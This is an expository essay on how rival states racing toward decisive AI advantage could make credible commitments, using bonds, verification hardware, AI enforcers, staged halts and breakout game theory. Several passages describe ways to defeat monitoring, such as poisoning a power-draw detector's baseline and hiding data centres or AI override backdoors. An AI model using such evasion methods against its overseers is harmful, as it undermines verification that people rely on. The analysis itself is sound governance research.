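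A ties its hands if it arranges to suffer a penalty, usually to its reputation, only when it breaks its promise. An American president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and foreign governments would object to a later attack. But voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if their own country gains, and foreign governments may no longer be able to punish anyone. Unless these penalties would lower A's payoff by at least 60, an aggressive A will make the promise, wait, and then break it.

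Patell and Guest suggest ways to make breaking a promise more politically damaging. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AI systems should behave, and Congress could claim more say over a first strike. Such a law would need to cover short operations. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might be over much sooner. New rules on secret AI weapons could also alarm rivals by making them think such weapons are close.

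### A bond that A forfeits if it attacks

A reducible cost is one that A incurs now and can recover later, depending on how it acts. Patell and Guest's main example is escrow, in which A gives something valuable to a third party, who keeps it if A breaks its promise. The table shows what an aggressive A would get in each case.

| What A does beforehand | If it then dominates B | If it keeps its promise |
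| --- | --- | --- |
| Pays a sunk or installment cost of 5 | 55 | −5 |
| Posts a bond of 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Posts a bond of 70 | −10 | 0 |

The bond deters an aggressive A only if it exceeds the gain from betrayal, which is 60 here. An aggressive A would still post the bond of 70, since keeping the promise is better than a war that reduces its payoff by 10. B therefore can't tell which type it faces, but it no longer needs to know. Patell and Guest find an exception when an aggressive A would rather fight now than hold an advantage it couldn't use. Such an A would refuse to post a large enough bond, so posting one would show that A was restrained.

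The bond usually works by changing A's incentives, without revealing A's intentions, so it has to stay large enough to deter A from seeking domination. If AI raises the gain from domination to 600, a bond of 70 is too small.

B may not need complete protection, however. In the model A is either harmless or strongly tempted, but real governments vary more. If B thinks A's gain from domination is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 60, a bond of 46 would leave a 23% chance of betrayal. B would expect to lose 9.3 by trusting A, slightly less than the 10 it would lose by fighting.

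Escrow has practical problems too. If A gets its bond back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest suggest using a large stock of AI chips in a country that A doesn't control as the bond. A could leave the chips there indefinitely and run its AI on them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if A attacked. But chips become outdated, so A would have to keep sending new ones, and the host would gain a lot of leverage over A.

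A might also take its bond back by force. If A had an even chance of succeeding, the bond would have to be above 120 instead of 60. A host that could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack would make the bond harder to retake, because A would have to strike B and the host at the same time.

### Making domination impossible

The surest reassurance would be what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that leaves A unable to dominate B later. An aggressive A couldn't give a real guarantee without giving up the domination it wants, although it could try to fake one. For example, A might build only AI systems that can't design decisive weapons, or systems that can but refuse to, no matter who asks.

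Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Even if they could, an AI that is good at science in general would make discoveries that A could turn into weapons without the AI's help. An AI that refuses to help A dominate B might still help build a successor that doesn't. To prevent this, each generation would have to pass the guarantee to the next, and nobody could be allowed to remove it. But if the first generation had a dangerous flaw, people would need to be able to change its goals.

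A could instead build the restriction into its weapons. In 1987, Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. But A would have reason to fake an attack so that the weapons would fire, and B would have reason to hide a real attack from them. A simpler lock, such as one that switches a missile off over B's territory, only has to detect the missile's location. But a missile that can never reach B also can't deter B from attacking, so a nuclear power is unlikely to restrict much of its arsenal this way. B would also have to be sure that A had no other weapons without locks.

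Patell and Guest also consider automatic degradation, in which a system disables some of A's assets if it detects that A has struck first. It might cut power to A's military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a partly automatic punishment. If any party reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A faster system could disarm an innocent country in response to a forged signal. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a loss of sovereignty today, and don't claim it should.

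### Promises to a rival that isn't sure

A stronger side would find it hardest to prove its restraint to a rival that is certain it will be dominated. Patell and Guest think convincing such a rival would take a lot of policy work and some technical breakthroughs, if it is possible at all, but they expect real rivals to be much less certain.

A's task is easier if B is unsure whether A will gain a decisive advantage. In the earlier example, B loses 10 from war and 40 from domination, so it should attack only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 25%. If B is certain that A will gain the advantage, A has to persuade B that the chance of A using it is no more than 25%. Now suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60% chance that A would get it. The chance that A could dominate B is then 30%. If A convinces B that there is a 20% chance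 it would hold back, the risk of domination falls to 24%, below the 25% threshold.

The same limit applies to changes in A's intentions. Even if B is sure that A is sincere today, B will attack if it is certain that A will gain the advantage and thinks A is more than 25% likely to turn aggressive. If nuclear retaliation raised the cost of war from 10 to 30, that limit would rise to 75%. If B expects to catch up eventually, A's promise only has to last until then.

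These results make modest steps such as regular talks, public commitments and a partial bond look more worthwhile than they would against a rival that expects the worst. But these steps may not remain enough. If A's lead grows and its AI starts producing new weapons, B will become surer of the danger, and A will have to offer more just as it comes to need B's goodwill less.

### What inspectors would have to show

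B also has to be able to check whether A is keeping its promises. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides this into two tasks. For the AI systems and computing that A declares, inspectors have to confirm that A trained and ran the models as it said, and that the models have the properties it claims. They also have to confirm that A isn't doing undeclared work in known data centres, and that it has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

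Letting inspectors go wherever they like could settle such questions. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that states seldom agree to this because inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may also expose secrets that would help it attack the other.

Suppose a state gains 20 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 10 if inspectors catch it. Inspectors then have to catch more than two-thirds of cheating to deter it. Suppose also that the deal is worth 5 to the inspecting side, and that attacking the other state is worth −10 to that side if its inspectors have learned nothing. If every 10 percentage points of detection reveal secrets that make an attack worth 2 more, the inspecting side does not gain by attacking unless detection exceeds 75%, so a deal is possible. If they make an attack worth 3 more, that limit falls to 50%, and no level of inspection can deter cheating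 without also making an attack worth more than the deal.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections gave away no military advantage, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect inspections, a state would know at once if its rival cheated, and would be no worse placed to respond than if there had been no deal. Fear of secret cheating therefore cannot explain arms races by itself, since states could remove the secrecy if it were safe.

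Coe and Vaynman's evidence includes Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed for a general limit on arms because they might have revealed its weaknesses. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without permission. Coe and Vaynman also find the problem throughout the Cold War, and calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of all arming over the past two centuries.

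*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this finding to AI. A large training run needs so many chips and so much electricity that outsiders can see signs of it. But the same data centre may also run commercial products and military programmes. Records of when its chips are busy could show how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, and a future AI might extract more information from those records than anyone can today. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes a similar point about small satellites and AI, which can help states both monitor an agreement and spy on each other.

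Daley expects these fears to reinforce each other. A country that worries about spying will release less information, so its rival will be less sure that it is complying and will probably demand more of it. Opponents of a treaty can then describe every possible way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify compliance. Daley proposes that engineers from both sides test inspection methods together before negotiating positions become fixed, and that each country have a way to check what inspectors have collected and kept.

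He also warns that a leader who expects a lasting, decisive advantage has little reason to accept monitoring. But Patell and Guest's argument suggests that the leader might gain more from monitoring than it lost in secrecy if monitoring kept a frightened rival from attacking.

### Verification technology in 2026

Engineers are trying to build tools that confirm compliance and reveal little else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on the cables leading in and out of a data centre. It would send inspectors a short digital fingerprint of all the data that passed through, and they couldn't reconstruct the data from the fingerprint. Later they could pick fingerprints at random and require the owner to submit the original data for checking in a secure facility. If the owner had altered the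 data, the fingerprints wouldn't match. By checking 3,200 records, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching an owner who had misreported one in every thousand.

Optical splitters would let the owner see exactly what the inspectors received, so neither side would have to trust a chip that the other could have tampered with. So far this is only a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it much harder to send the results of secret work out of the data centre through the cables. It wouldn't stop the work itself, and guards would still have to stop people carrying the results out.

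Someone still has to check that the owner did the declared work. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes repeating samples of that work on computers supplied by both sides and comparing the results. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot version on a single rack of AI chips.

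Another approach is to measure how much electricity a chip draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, an advanced AI chip, and recorded 23 hours of activity. A detector built using only recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches in which the chip was secretly training a model. In a test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in almost nine hours.

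However, the detector needs a recording that contains only permitted work to compare against. An owner who secretly trained a model while the inspectors made that recording could stop the detector from catching hidden training later. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work that set the alarm level, the detector missed all hidden training of one kind and gave no sign that anything was wrong. He also used a very small model and didn't test the detector against an owner who adapted to it.

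Some tools are nearly ready. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ways to check where exported chips are, who is using them and for what. The United States could introduce all of these in about a year, and they think the methods could later help monitor international agreements. Secure areas built into chips could prove what a chip had done without revealing trade secrets, but they are further from ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that they don't yet work for tasks spread across many chips, and the most advanced models train on hundreds or thousands at once.

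Finding hidden data centres may be the hardest part. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but around a million would remain untraced. Satellites can usually spot a site with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to spot. One a tenth as large uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

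Those estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide a site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They think new chips are easier to track, because only a few companies can make them. A breakout is an attempt to win a decisive strategic advantage in breach of an agreement. Whether a hidden site would be enough for one depends on how much computing power a breakout takes, and better algorithms keep lowering that amount.

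The technology is therefore closer to verifying a limit on large training runs than to verifying a foreclosure guarantee. Power sensors and network taps can help show how much training a country does, but they can't show that its AI would refuse to design a weapon.

Politics may limit verification more than engineering does. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a workable scheme for data centres but expects severe political obstacles to inspecting AI in weapons, the use B would fear most. Neither the Chinese nor the US government yet requires AI companies to admit independent evaluators during training, so each would be asking the other for access it doesn't require at home. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms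 but that no outside evaluator has a continuing role in the lab. In the United States, such a role is only a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive.

### AI as the enforcer

Even with perfect inspection, B could only find out that A had broken its promise. Within a country, people can rely on contracts because the state will punish anyone who breaks them, but great powers have no authority above them. Forethought suggests that AI could partly fill this gap by letting a state bind itself. A would build AI systems that carried out the agreement even against A's interests. For example, they might run A's data centres and refuse to start a forbidden training run. B would still have to worry that A's engineers had left themselves a secret way to override the systems.

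The rivals could instead build the enforcer together and give it enough military power to punish either of them. States have sometimes created an authority over themselves, as when the American states handed control of the armed forces to a federal government, but rival great powers have never trusted any institution that far. An AI enforcer might offer stronger assurances than any human institution that it would keep following fixed rules.

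If it worked, it might end the "Thucydides trap", named after the ancient Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. A declining power would have no reason to attack a rising one that couldn't break its promises. It would also solve the problem of the shrinking bond, as long as the enforcer's forces grew along with the economies it policed.

For this to happen, AI systems would first have to be able to work out a deal. Conflicting goals wouldn't necessarily prevent that. Rivals who want something they can't share could draw lots for it, like Powell's two princes, and an enforcer could make the loser accept the result. Drawing lots wouldn't help if one government valued its rival's losses for their own sake. The AI systems might also have instructions to make incompatible demands, and better reasoning wouldn't necessarily let them drop those demands.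 So capable AI systems could plausibly design such a deal, but it isn't safe to assume they would agree on one.

Leaders would also have to trust the enforcer. As armed forces and economies become more automated, leaders may come to depend on AI advisers, and those advisers could explain why a deal was better than the alternative. Leaders would not need to trust the enforcer completely. With the earlier numbers, B should prefer the enforcer to war as long as the chance that it fails and lets A dominate is below 25%. If B would lose 100 instead of 40 from a failure, because the enforcer might turn its weapons on everyone, the limit falls to 10%.

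Current policy conflicts with letting an AI enforce promises without human approval, because the United States and China reached an understanding in November that people should stay involved in major military decisions. An enforcer that needed Trump's or Xi's permission before punishing their countries would deter neither of them. Leaders would also find it harder to trust an AI that might fight against them than one that fights for them.

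A and B would also need a good enough way to inspect the enforcer. They could examine its code together and keep the enforcer in joint custody, which they couldn't do with a human official. But examining an AI's internal workings doesn't yet reliably show how it will behave, and A and B would also have to check every tool they used for the inspection. Either side might also sabotage the enforcer during training.

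On the other hand, a trusted AI could be an unusually good inspector. It could examine everything in a military data centre, report only whether the country had complied, and then delete what it had seen. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a deal would always be possible if the AI revealed nothing else. This seems the most promising part of the idea, because an unarmed inspector would need much less trust than an enforcer with an army.

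All this would have to be ready before anyone gained a decisive advantage, which may be the hardest condition to meet. The leader will probably be the first to have AI good enough to act as an enforcer, and by then it may be close to dominating its rivals. The enforcer might not need superhuman intelligence, since many trustworthy AI systems with human-level abilities could be enough. Fear of falling hopelessly behind within months might make the weaker side negotiate quickly, but it could also make that side attack. The verification tools a deal would need are still mostly designs and small pilots.

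Even if the rivals met all these conditions, the deal would still reflect who held power when they made it. If the AI systems were loyal to leaders personally, the leaders of the great powers could agree to divide the world's wealth between themselves and have the enforcer protect the deal. Dictators eventually die, and coups or foreign pressure have removed many of them earlier, but an AI enforcer might not die and would have no outside rival. Patell and Guest raise a related worry that if AI systems can be made to follow fixed principles permanently, a method that could lock in respect for sovereignty could also lock in something much worse.

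An expiry date would let later governments change bad terms, though they would have to renegotiate with whoever was strongest by then. Forethought also mentions restricting deals to certain resources. Similarly, an enforcer might be limited to stopping attacks across borders, leaving each country's politics alone. Citizens could still replace their own government, but other countries could no longer use force to stop a dictator from massacring his own people.

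## Which sequences of steps can reach a better outcome

A large enough bond or a trusted enforcer could make a promise credible, but rivals would still have to get from today's race to the point where either exists. Along the way, one of them might do better by quitting, cheating or attacking. An outcome is reachable only if some sequence of steps leads to it without ever giving an actor who could block it an incentive to do any of these.

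Let Vᵢ(t) be what actor i expects from going on at step t, and Dᵢ(t) what it expects from its best deviation, which might be holding out for better terms, starting a war or attempting a breakout. The sequence works if

Vᵢ(t) ≥ Dᵢ(t)

for every step t and every actor i able to block that step. Vᵢ(t) has to reflect what the other actors will want to do later, whatever they have promised. A plan that would end in a Pareto improvement can therefore fail because of one bad step in the middle.

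### A test for one step

Suppose an actor that has signed an agreement considers a breakout. Let C be the value of continuing to cooperate, W the value of winning, and P the value of getting caught and going back to the race. If the breakout would succeed with probability q, the actor prefers to cooperate as long as C ≥ qW + (1 − q)P. Rearranging gives

q ≤ (C − P)/(W − P).

In Forethought's model of the United States and China, which values outcomes on a logarithmic scale, an even split is worth 3.70 to each side, winning everything is worth 4, and a race at even odds is worth 2. A government with these values would keep to the deal even if a breakout was more likely than not to succeed, as long as the chance of success was below 85% (1.70/2).

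A government that values every unit of resources equally is harder to satisfy. It values the split at 5,000 and an even race at about the same, so returning to the race would be no punishment, and even a small chance of success would tempt it. But if the renewed race would destroy half the prize, P is 2,500 and W is 10,000, so the limit is 2,500/7,500, or 33%.

If a breakout fails only when the other side notices it in time, deterring the first government requires monitors to catch at least 15% of attempts, and deterring the second requires at least 67%. B can't easily tell which kind of government A has, so B would be wise to plan for the second.

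### How the last step can undo the first

Suppose an agreement has three steps, and the chance that a breakout succeeds rises as AI improves, from 10% at step 1 to 60% at step 2 and 90% at step 3. A can break out at steps 1 and 3, and B at step 2. Both value outcomes on the logarithmic scale, where losing is worth 0. A failed breakout returns both to an even race, which is worth 2 to each.

We can solve this by working backwards from the end. At step 3, A's chance of success is above the 85% limit, so A breaks out. B foresees this at step 2. If B continues, it has a 90% chance of ending up with 0 and a 10% chance of ending up with 2, so it breaks out first. A foresees that and breaks out at step 1, although it will probably fail.

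| Step | Who can break out | Chance of success | Value of going on | Value of breaking out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | A | 90% | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| 2 | B | 60% | 0.20 | 3.20 |
| 1 | A | 10% | 0.80 | 2.20 |

A ends up with 2.2 on average and B with 1.8, although each could have had 3.70. Taken alone, steps 1 and 2 pass the test easily. If the chance at step 3 were 80% instead of 90%, A would cooperate there, so both sides would cooperate at every step.

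A harsher penalty at step 3 would also work if it lowered A's expected chance of winning the renewed race from 50% to about 25% or less, perhaps by making A forfeit many of its chips. B will go on at step 2 as long as it thinks the chance that A will break out later is no more than 14%. Rivals therefore don't have to settle every detail of the final step before they start, but they do need a fairly convincing plan for it.

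### Growing together

Two powers can keep the chance of a successful breakout from rising by growing at the same pace. Forethought suggests they could do this by each retaliating against the other's small violations. It gives three conditions for this to work: each side can see the other's resources and capabilities well enough, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation.

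The faster AI improves, the harder the first two conditions are to meet. Suppose both sides' capabilities double every year, and A secretly starts growing at twice the agreed rate. If B notices after three months, A is 19% ahead. If capabilities instead double every month, the same delay gives A an eightfold lead. A monitoring system that works today could become useless during an intelligence explosion unless the parties also agree to slow down.

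Cold War arms control is a partial precedent. The SALT and START treaties limited nuclear arsenals and relied on satellites and, later, on-site inspections to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other's missiles and neither could gain much by striking first. Forethought thinks rivals in AI might similarly agree to each leave the other a way to disable its AI systems. Either side would then need a much larger lead before a breakout made sense.

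*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out how the argument for deterrence by sabotage leads to a similar plan. On that argument, the safest likely path to superintelligence is for the United States and China to raise their capabilities slowly together, while each can still sabotage the other. This depends on the United States being willing to back down from a solo attempt rather than risk a world war. Forethought is less confident in this kind of deterrence, because a state might be able to assemble the key technologies for a breakout in secret.

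### Deals that expire

Rivals who can't agree on the distant future could start with a shorter-term deal. Forethought imagines one that covers only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be.

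A short deal is also easier to reach because less depends on its terms. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) divides cooperation into bargaining over a deal and then enforcing it. The more states care about the future, the more reason they have to keep a deal, but also to hold out for a better one. If the parties divide a prize of 1 every year and value each year's prize at 0.9 times the previous year's, an extra tenth of each prize is worth 0.1 in a one-year deal and 1 in a permanent one.

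When a short deal ends, the two sides must bargain again, so each has a reason to strengthen its position beforehand. Suppose the next deal will divide 1,000 units, equally if the two sides are equally strong. Either side can raise its share to 60% by spending 20 units on AI before the negotiation, unless the other does the same. Spending 20 units to gain 100 is worthwhile, so both sides do it, and each still gets half but has lost the 20 units it spent. If the spending also makes an accident more likely, both sides bear that added risk as well.

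The parties could avoid much of this by agreeing that the old terms continue until both accept new ones. A stronger position would then help A in the talks only if it let A threaten a breakout. Such an agreement protects the weaker side from ordinary hard bargaining but also makes a bad deal harder to change.

### Small concessions that add up

A sequence can pass the test at every step and still ruin one of the parties. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models two states that divide territory each year. Each state's share this year determines its chance of winning a war next year. State A proposes each division, and state B either accepts it or fights.

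If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, A can take an extra slice every year of

c(1 − d)²,

where c is B's cost of war and d is the value of next year's payoff relative to this year's. If c = 1 and d = 0.9, the slice is 1% of the territory. No slice is ever worth a war to B, yet if the two states start out equal, B has nothing left after 50 years. If territory had no effect on power, A would take 10% at once and then stop.

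The long-run result depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of war. The table uses the same values of c and d, and the two states again start out equal.

| Rise in A's chance of winning for each extra 1% of territory | Long-run result |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 points | A's share levels off at 70% |
| 1 point | B loses everything after 50 years |
| 1.5 points | B loses everything after about 30 years |

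Conceding computing power would be dangerous if a small advantage in AI brought a large military one. A weaker state should compare the result of each proposed step with both its original position and its current one. Otherwise it may accept a long series of small losses that it would have refused if they had been demanded all at once.

War can still break out in Fearon's model if one concession causes a sudden jump in power. His example is a river that protects a state's capital, where giving up the near bank would expose the state to rapid conquest. Handing over the weights of a frontier AI model could have a similar effect. Dividing concessions into smaller steps would not prevent such a war, because even a small step past the critical point would cause the whole jump.

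### Technology in return for restraint

A leader could also offer its rival money or technology in return for not racing, and may do better by offering technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a leader and a follower who may each do research until one of them discovers transformative AI. Research sometimes causes accidents that harm both. Under the agreement they model, the follower stops its own research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, the race resumes.

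Cash payments often fail to prevent a race because of the same backward reasoning as in the three-step example. If the leader pays cash, its technological lead keeps growing. Eventually the follower is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader stops paying. The follower foresees this and resumes racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects that and stops paying even earlier. This reasoning repeats back to the start, so no deal is possible. Paying everything upfront doesn't help either, because the follower can take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the follower close enough to remain a threat.

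For both sides to cooperate, the follower has to be close behind the leader, but not too close. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, they cooperate only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather share nothing. Higher stakes can make cooperation possible. If losing the race were only a quarter as bad in this example, the two sides wouldn't cooperate at any gap, because the leader would have too little to fear from a race.

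Stafford and Trager find that a leader and a follower can sustain a technology-sharing deal even if one side can't see whether the other is cheating, though this works best when transformative AI is still far away. The follower concedes that the leader will get there first, and the leader doesn't share its final discovery. In the model, losing does a fixed amount of harm, which the follower may accept in return for years of free technology. A government that expected the winner to end its independence would be much less likely to accept such a deal.

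One historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a draft that only prohibited the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, and the final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

It is unclear how much of this success is due to technology sharing. American security guarantees also gave allies less reason to build a bomb, and some studies find that civilian nuclear assistance makes a weapons programme more likely. Stafford and Trager reply that suppliers tightened their conditions after India's nuclear test in 1974, and that the prospect of assistance then persuaded some countries to join the treaty. AI may be harder to divide this way, since a model that is good at civilian research may also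 help its owner build a more powerful successor.

### A joint laboratory

If the two leading countries developed AI together, neither would fall behind the other. Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. The month before, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched recent American reasoning models, they argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that collaboration was the rational American response to China's progress.

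Whether a joint laboratory passes the test depends largely on who could take it over. If both countries always held complete copies of its models and had similar numbers of chips, leaving would give neither a lead. If the only copy were in a data centre in one country, that country could expel the other's staff and keep everything, and its chance of a successful breakout might be well above 85%. Splitting the laboratory's hardware between the two countries, so that neither half could work alone, would reduce this danger but make the system easier to sabotage.

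Forethought describes a broader version, in which rivals gradually merge functions they now duplicate. European countries did this with trade policy and, in many cases, their currency, partly to make war between them less likely. But they began after a war had settled who was strongest, and most of them had a common ally in the United States.

The attempt to put nuclear technology under international control is a less encouraging precedent. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* studies the years from 1944 to 1951 and finds that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946, failed partly over the order of steps. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until international controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and either order would have left one side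 exposed during the transition.

### A staged halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a longer sequence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. They present the sequence as one possible path, and do not recommend it as such:

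1. The United States and China make joint declarations, begin tracking chips and fund research on verification.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential information every year and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The agreement takes effect and halts progress towards superintelligence.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its effects.
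6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The early stages require little of either side and give neither much chance of a breakout. The American and Chinese governments have already agreed on a channel for serious incidents, a stage 2 step. But Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement in a Hoover Institution working paper from June, and the talks since then have not limited AI development.

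In Stage 4, which is far more demanding, the agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 model needed. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would start with the largest data centres on the first day and take up to two years to reach the smallest.

Existing chips could stay in use for permitted work, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might make a breakout too quick to stop. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the training limit in less than three hours. A state would have to go past the limit to build superintelligence, but nobody knows how far. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a breakout might take a decade or more. But they would also lose today's beneficial uses of AI, so they might not sign an agreement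 that required this.

The agreement would also restrict AI research, and this is its most controversial provision. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, 41 chips could do what 10,000 do now. Without limits on research, the chance of a successful hidden breakout would therefore keep rising, as in the three-step example.

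The agreement is designed to be hard to leave. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, remove or disable its large groups of chips and its equipment for making more. A powerful state could leave without doing this. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's chips, though their draft does not require this.

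A government's view of the danger also affects whether it would comply. The government that values every unit equally cooperates only if a breakout has at most a 33% chance of success. But if it thinks superintelligence built in a hurry has a 30% chance of destroying everything, W falls from 10,000 to 7,000 and the limit rises to 56%. If it puts that chance at 50%, no breakout is worth attempting. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is worried enough yet to agree to a halt.

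Stage 6 is the least developed part of the sequence, although the earlier stages depend on it. When the restrictions end, whoever builds superintelligence first could gain the advantage that the agreement was meant to prevent. States that expect a race would have reason to prepare for it during the halt. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions. The parties would probably need to agree on at least the outline of such a project before stage 4.

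### Pressing a rival to cooperate

When one side sees a better outcome and the other refuses to consider it, Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* argues for putting pressure on the unwilling side to accept an arrangement that benefits both. Each side can either cooperate, by building defences that don't threaten the other, or seek domination. The table gives Drexler's payoffs, with A's first. The question marks mean that nobody knows how a contest between two sides seeking domination would end.

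| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| A seeks domination | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

Drexler expects AI to bring such abundance that cooperation would give each side almost as much as victory. He says informed states with enough confidence in each other would choose to cooperate. He thinks states don't do so because they assume mutual security is technically impossible. Since neither side will accept subordination, an arms race then looks like the only realistic option. Drexler finds it odd that people who expect superintelligence to be able to do almost anything assume it can't make defence work.

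Leaders may well be overlooking this option, but knowing that cooperation is possible is not enough to make them choose it. If B cooperates, A gets 95 by cooperating and 100 by dominating. If B seeks domination, A also does better to compete, assuming A has an even chance of winning. Defences and monitoring therefore also have to make domination likely enough to fail. If a failed attempt leads to a contest at even odds, worth 0 on average, A cooperates as long as the attempt has less than a 95% chance of success.

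Drexler concedes that the payoffs may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or recovering lost territory. If victory were worth 200 instead of 100, an even contest would be worth 50, and the limit would fall to 30%.

Whether AI will favour defence is also uncertain. Drexler expects it to let states mass-produce weapons with strict, verifiable limits on their use, and monitor dangers such as pathogen synthesis. Scher and colleagues reply that even if AI eventually favours defence, it may favour attackers first. AI might be able to break into critical computer systems before anyone has used it to secure them. The transition to Drexler's outcome would then include a period in which a breakout was more likely to succeed.

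Drexler uses the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between warnings and threats to separate acceptable pressure from blackmail. A warns B when it says what it will have good reason to do anyway, and threatens B when it commits to an action it would rather not carry out. Suppose that if B refuses to cooperate, A would get −10 by building more weapons and −30 by doing nothing. A would be giving a warning if it said it would build more weapons, but making a threat if it said it would bomb B's data centres, which would leave A with −50 after retaliation. Drexler thinks warnings about the dangers of an arms race would be more credible and less provocative than threats.

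B can't see A's payoffs, however, so it may not be able to tell whether it has received a threat or a warning. A can also change those payoffs by first building factories that make weapons cheaply. Arming then becomes A's best response to a refusal, which turns what would have been a threat into a warning. A better test is whether A would have built the factories if it had wanted nothing from B. Outsiders may be able to judge this from when A built the factories and what else the factories could produce.

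Drexler adds that if B understands that mutual security is possible and still rejects it, its refusal suggests hostile intent, and arming further is a natural response for A. But B might instead refuse because it doubts the inspections or suspects that A could quickly turn its defensive systems into offensive ones. If A treats every refusal as hostile, its pressure could start the arms race it was meant to prevent. Drexler says B should be free to apply similar pressure to A, which is a useful check on whether A's proposal is as fair as A thinks.

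### Blockers at home

Governments also need people at home to accept each step. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) examines why rulers sometimes block changes that would make their country richer. A richer country would give them more to tax, but they might also lose their position because of the change. The table illustrates this argument with a change that raises a ruler's revenue from 100 to 150.

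| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power without the change | With the change | Expected revenue without and with it | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure | 99% | 95% | 99, 142.5 | Accepts |
| Threatened | 90% | 50% | 90, 75 | Blocks |
| Already likely to fall | 30% | 25% | 30, 37.5 | Accepts |

Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why industry spread unevenly in the nineteenth century. The landed elites of Britain and Germany felt secure enough to accept industry, but the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary feared revolution and resisted even railways. Between 1800 and 1913, industrial output per person rose about sevenfold in Britain but only about threefold in Russia.

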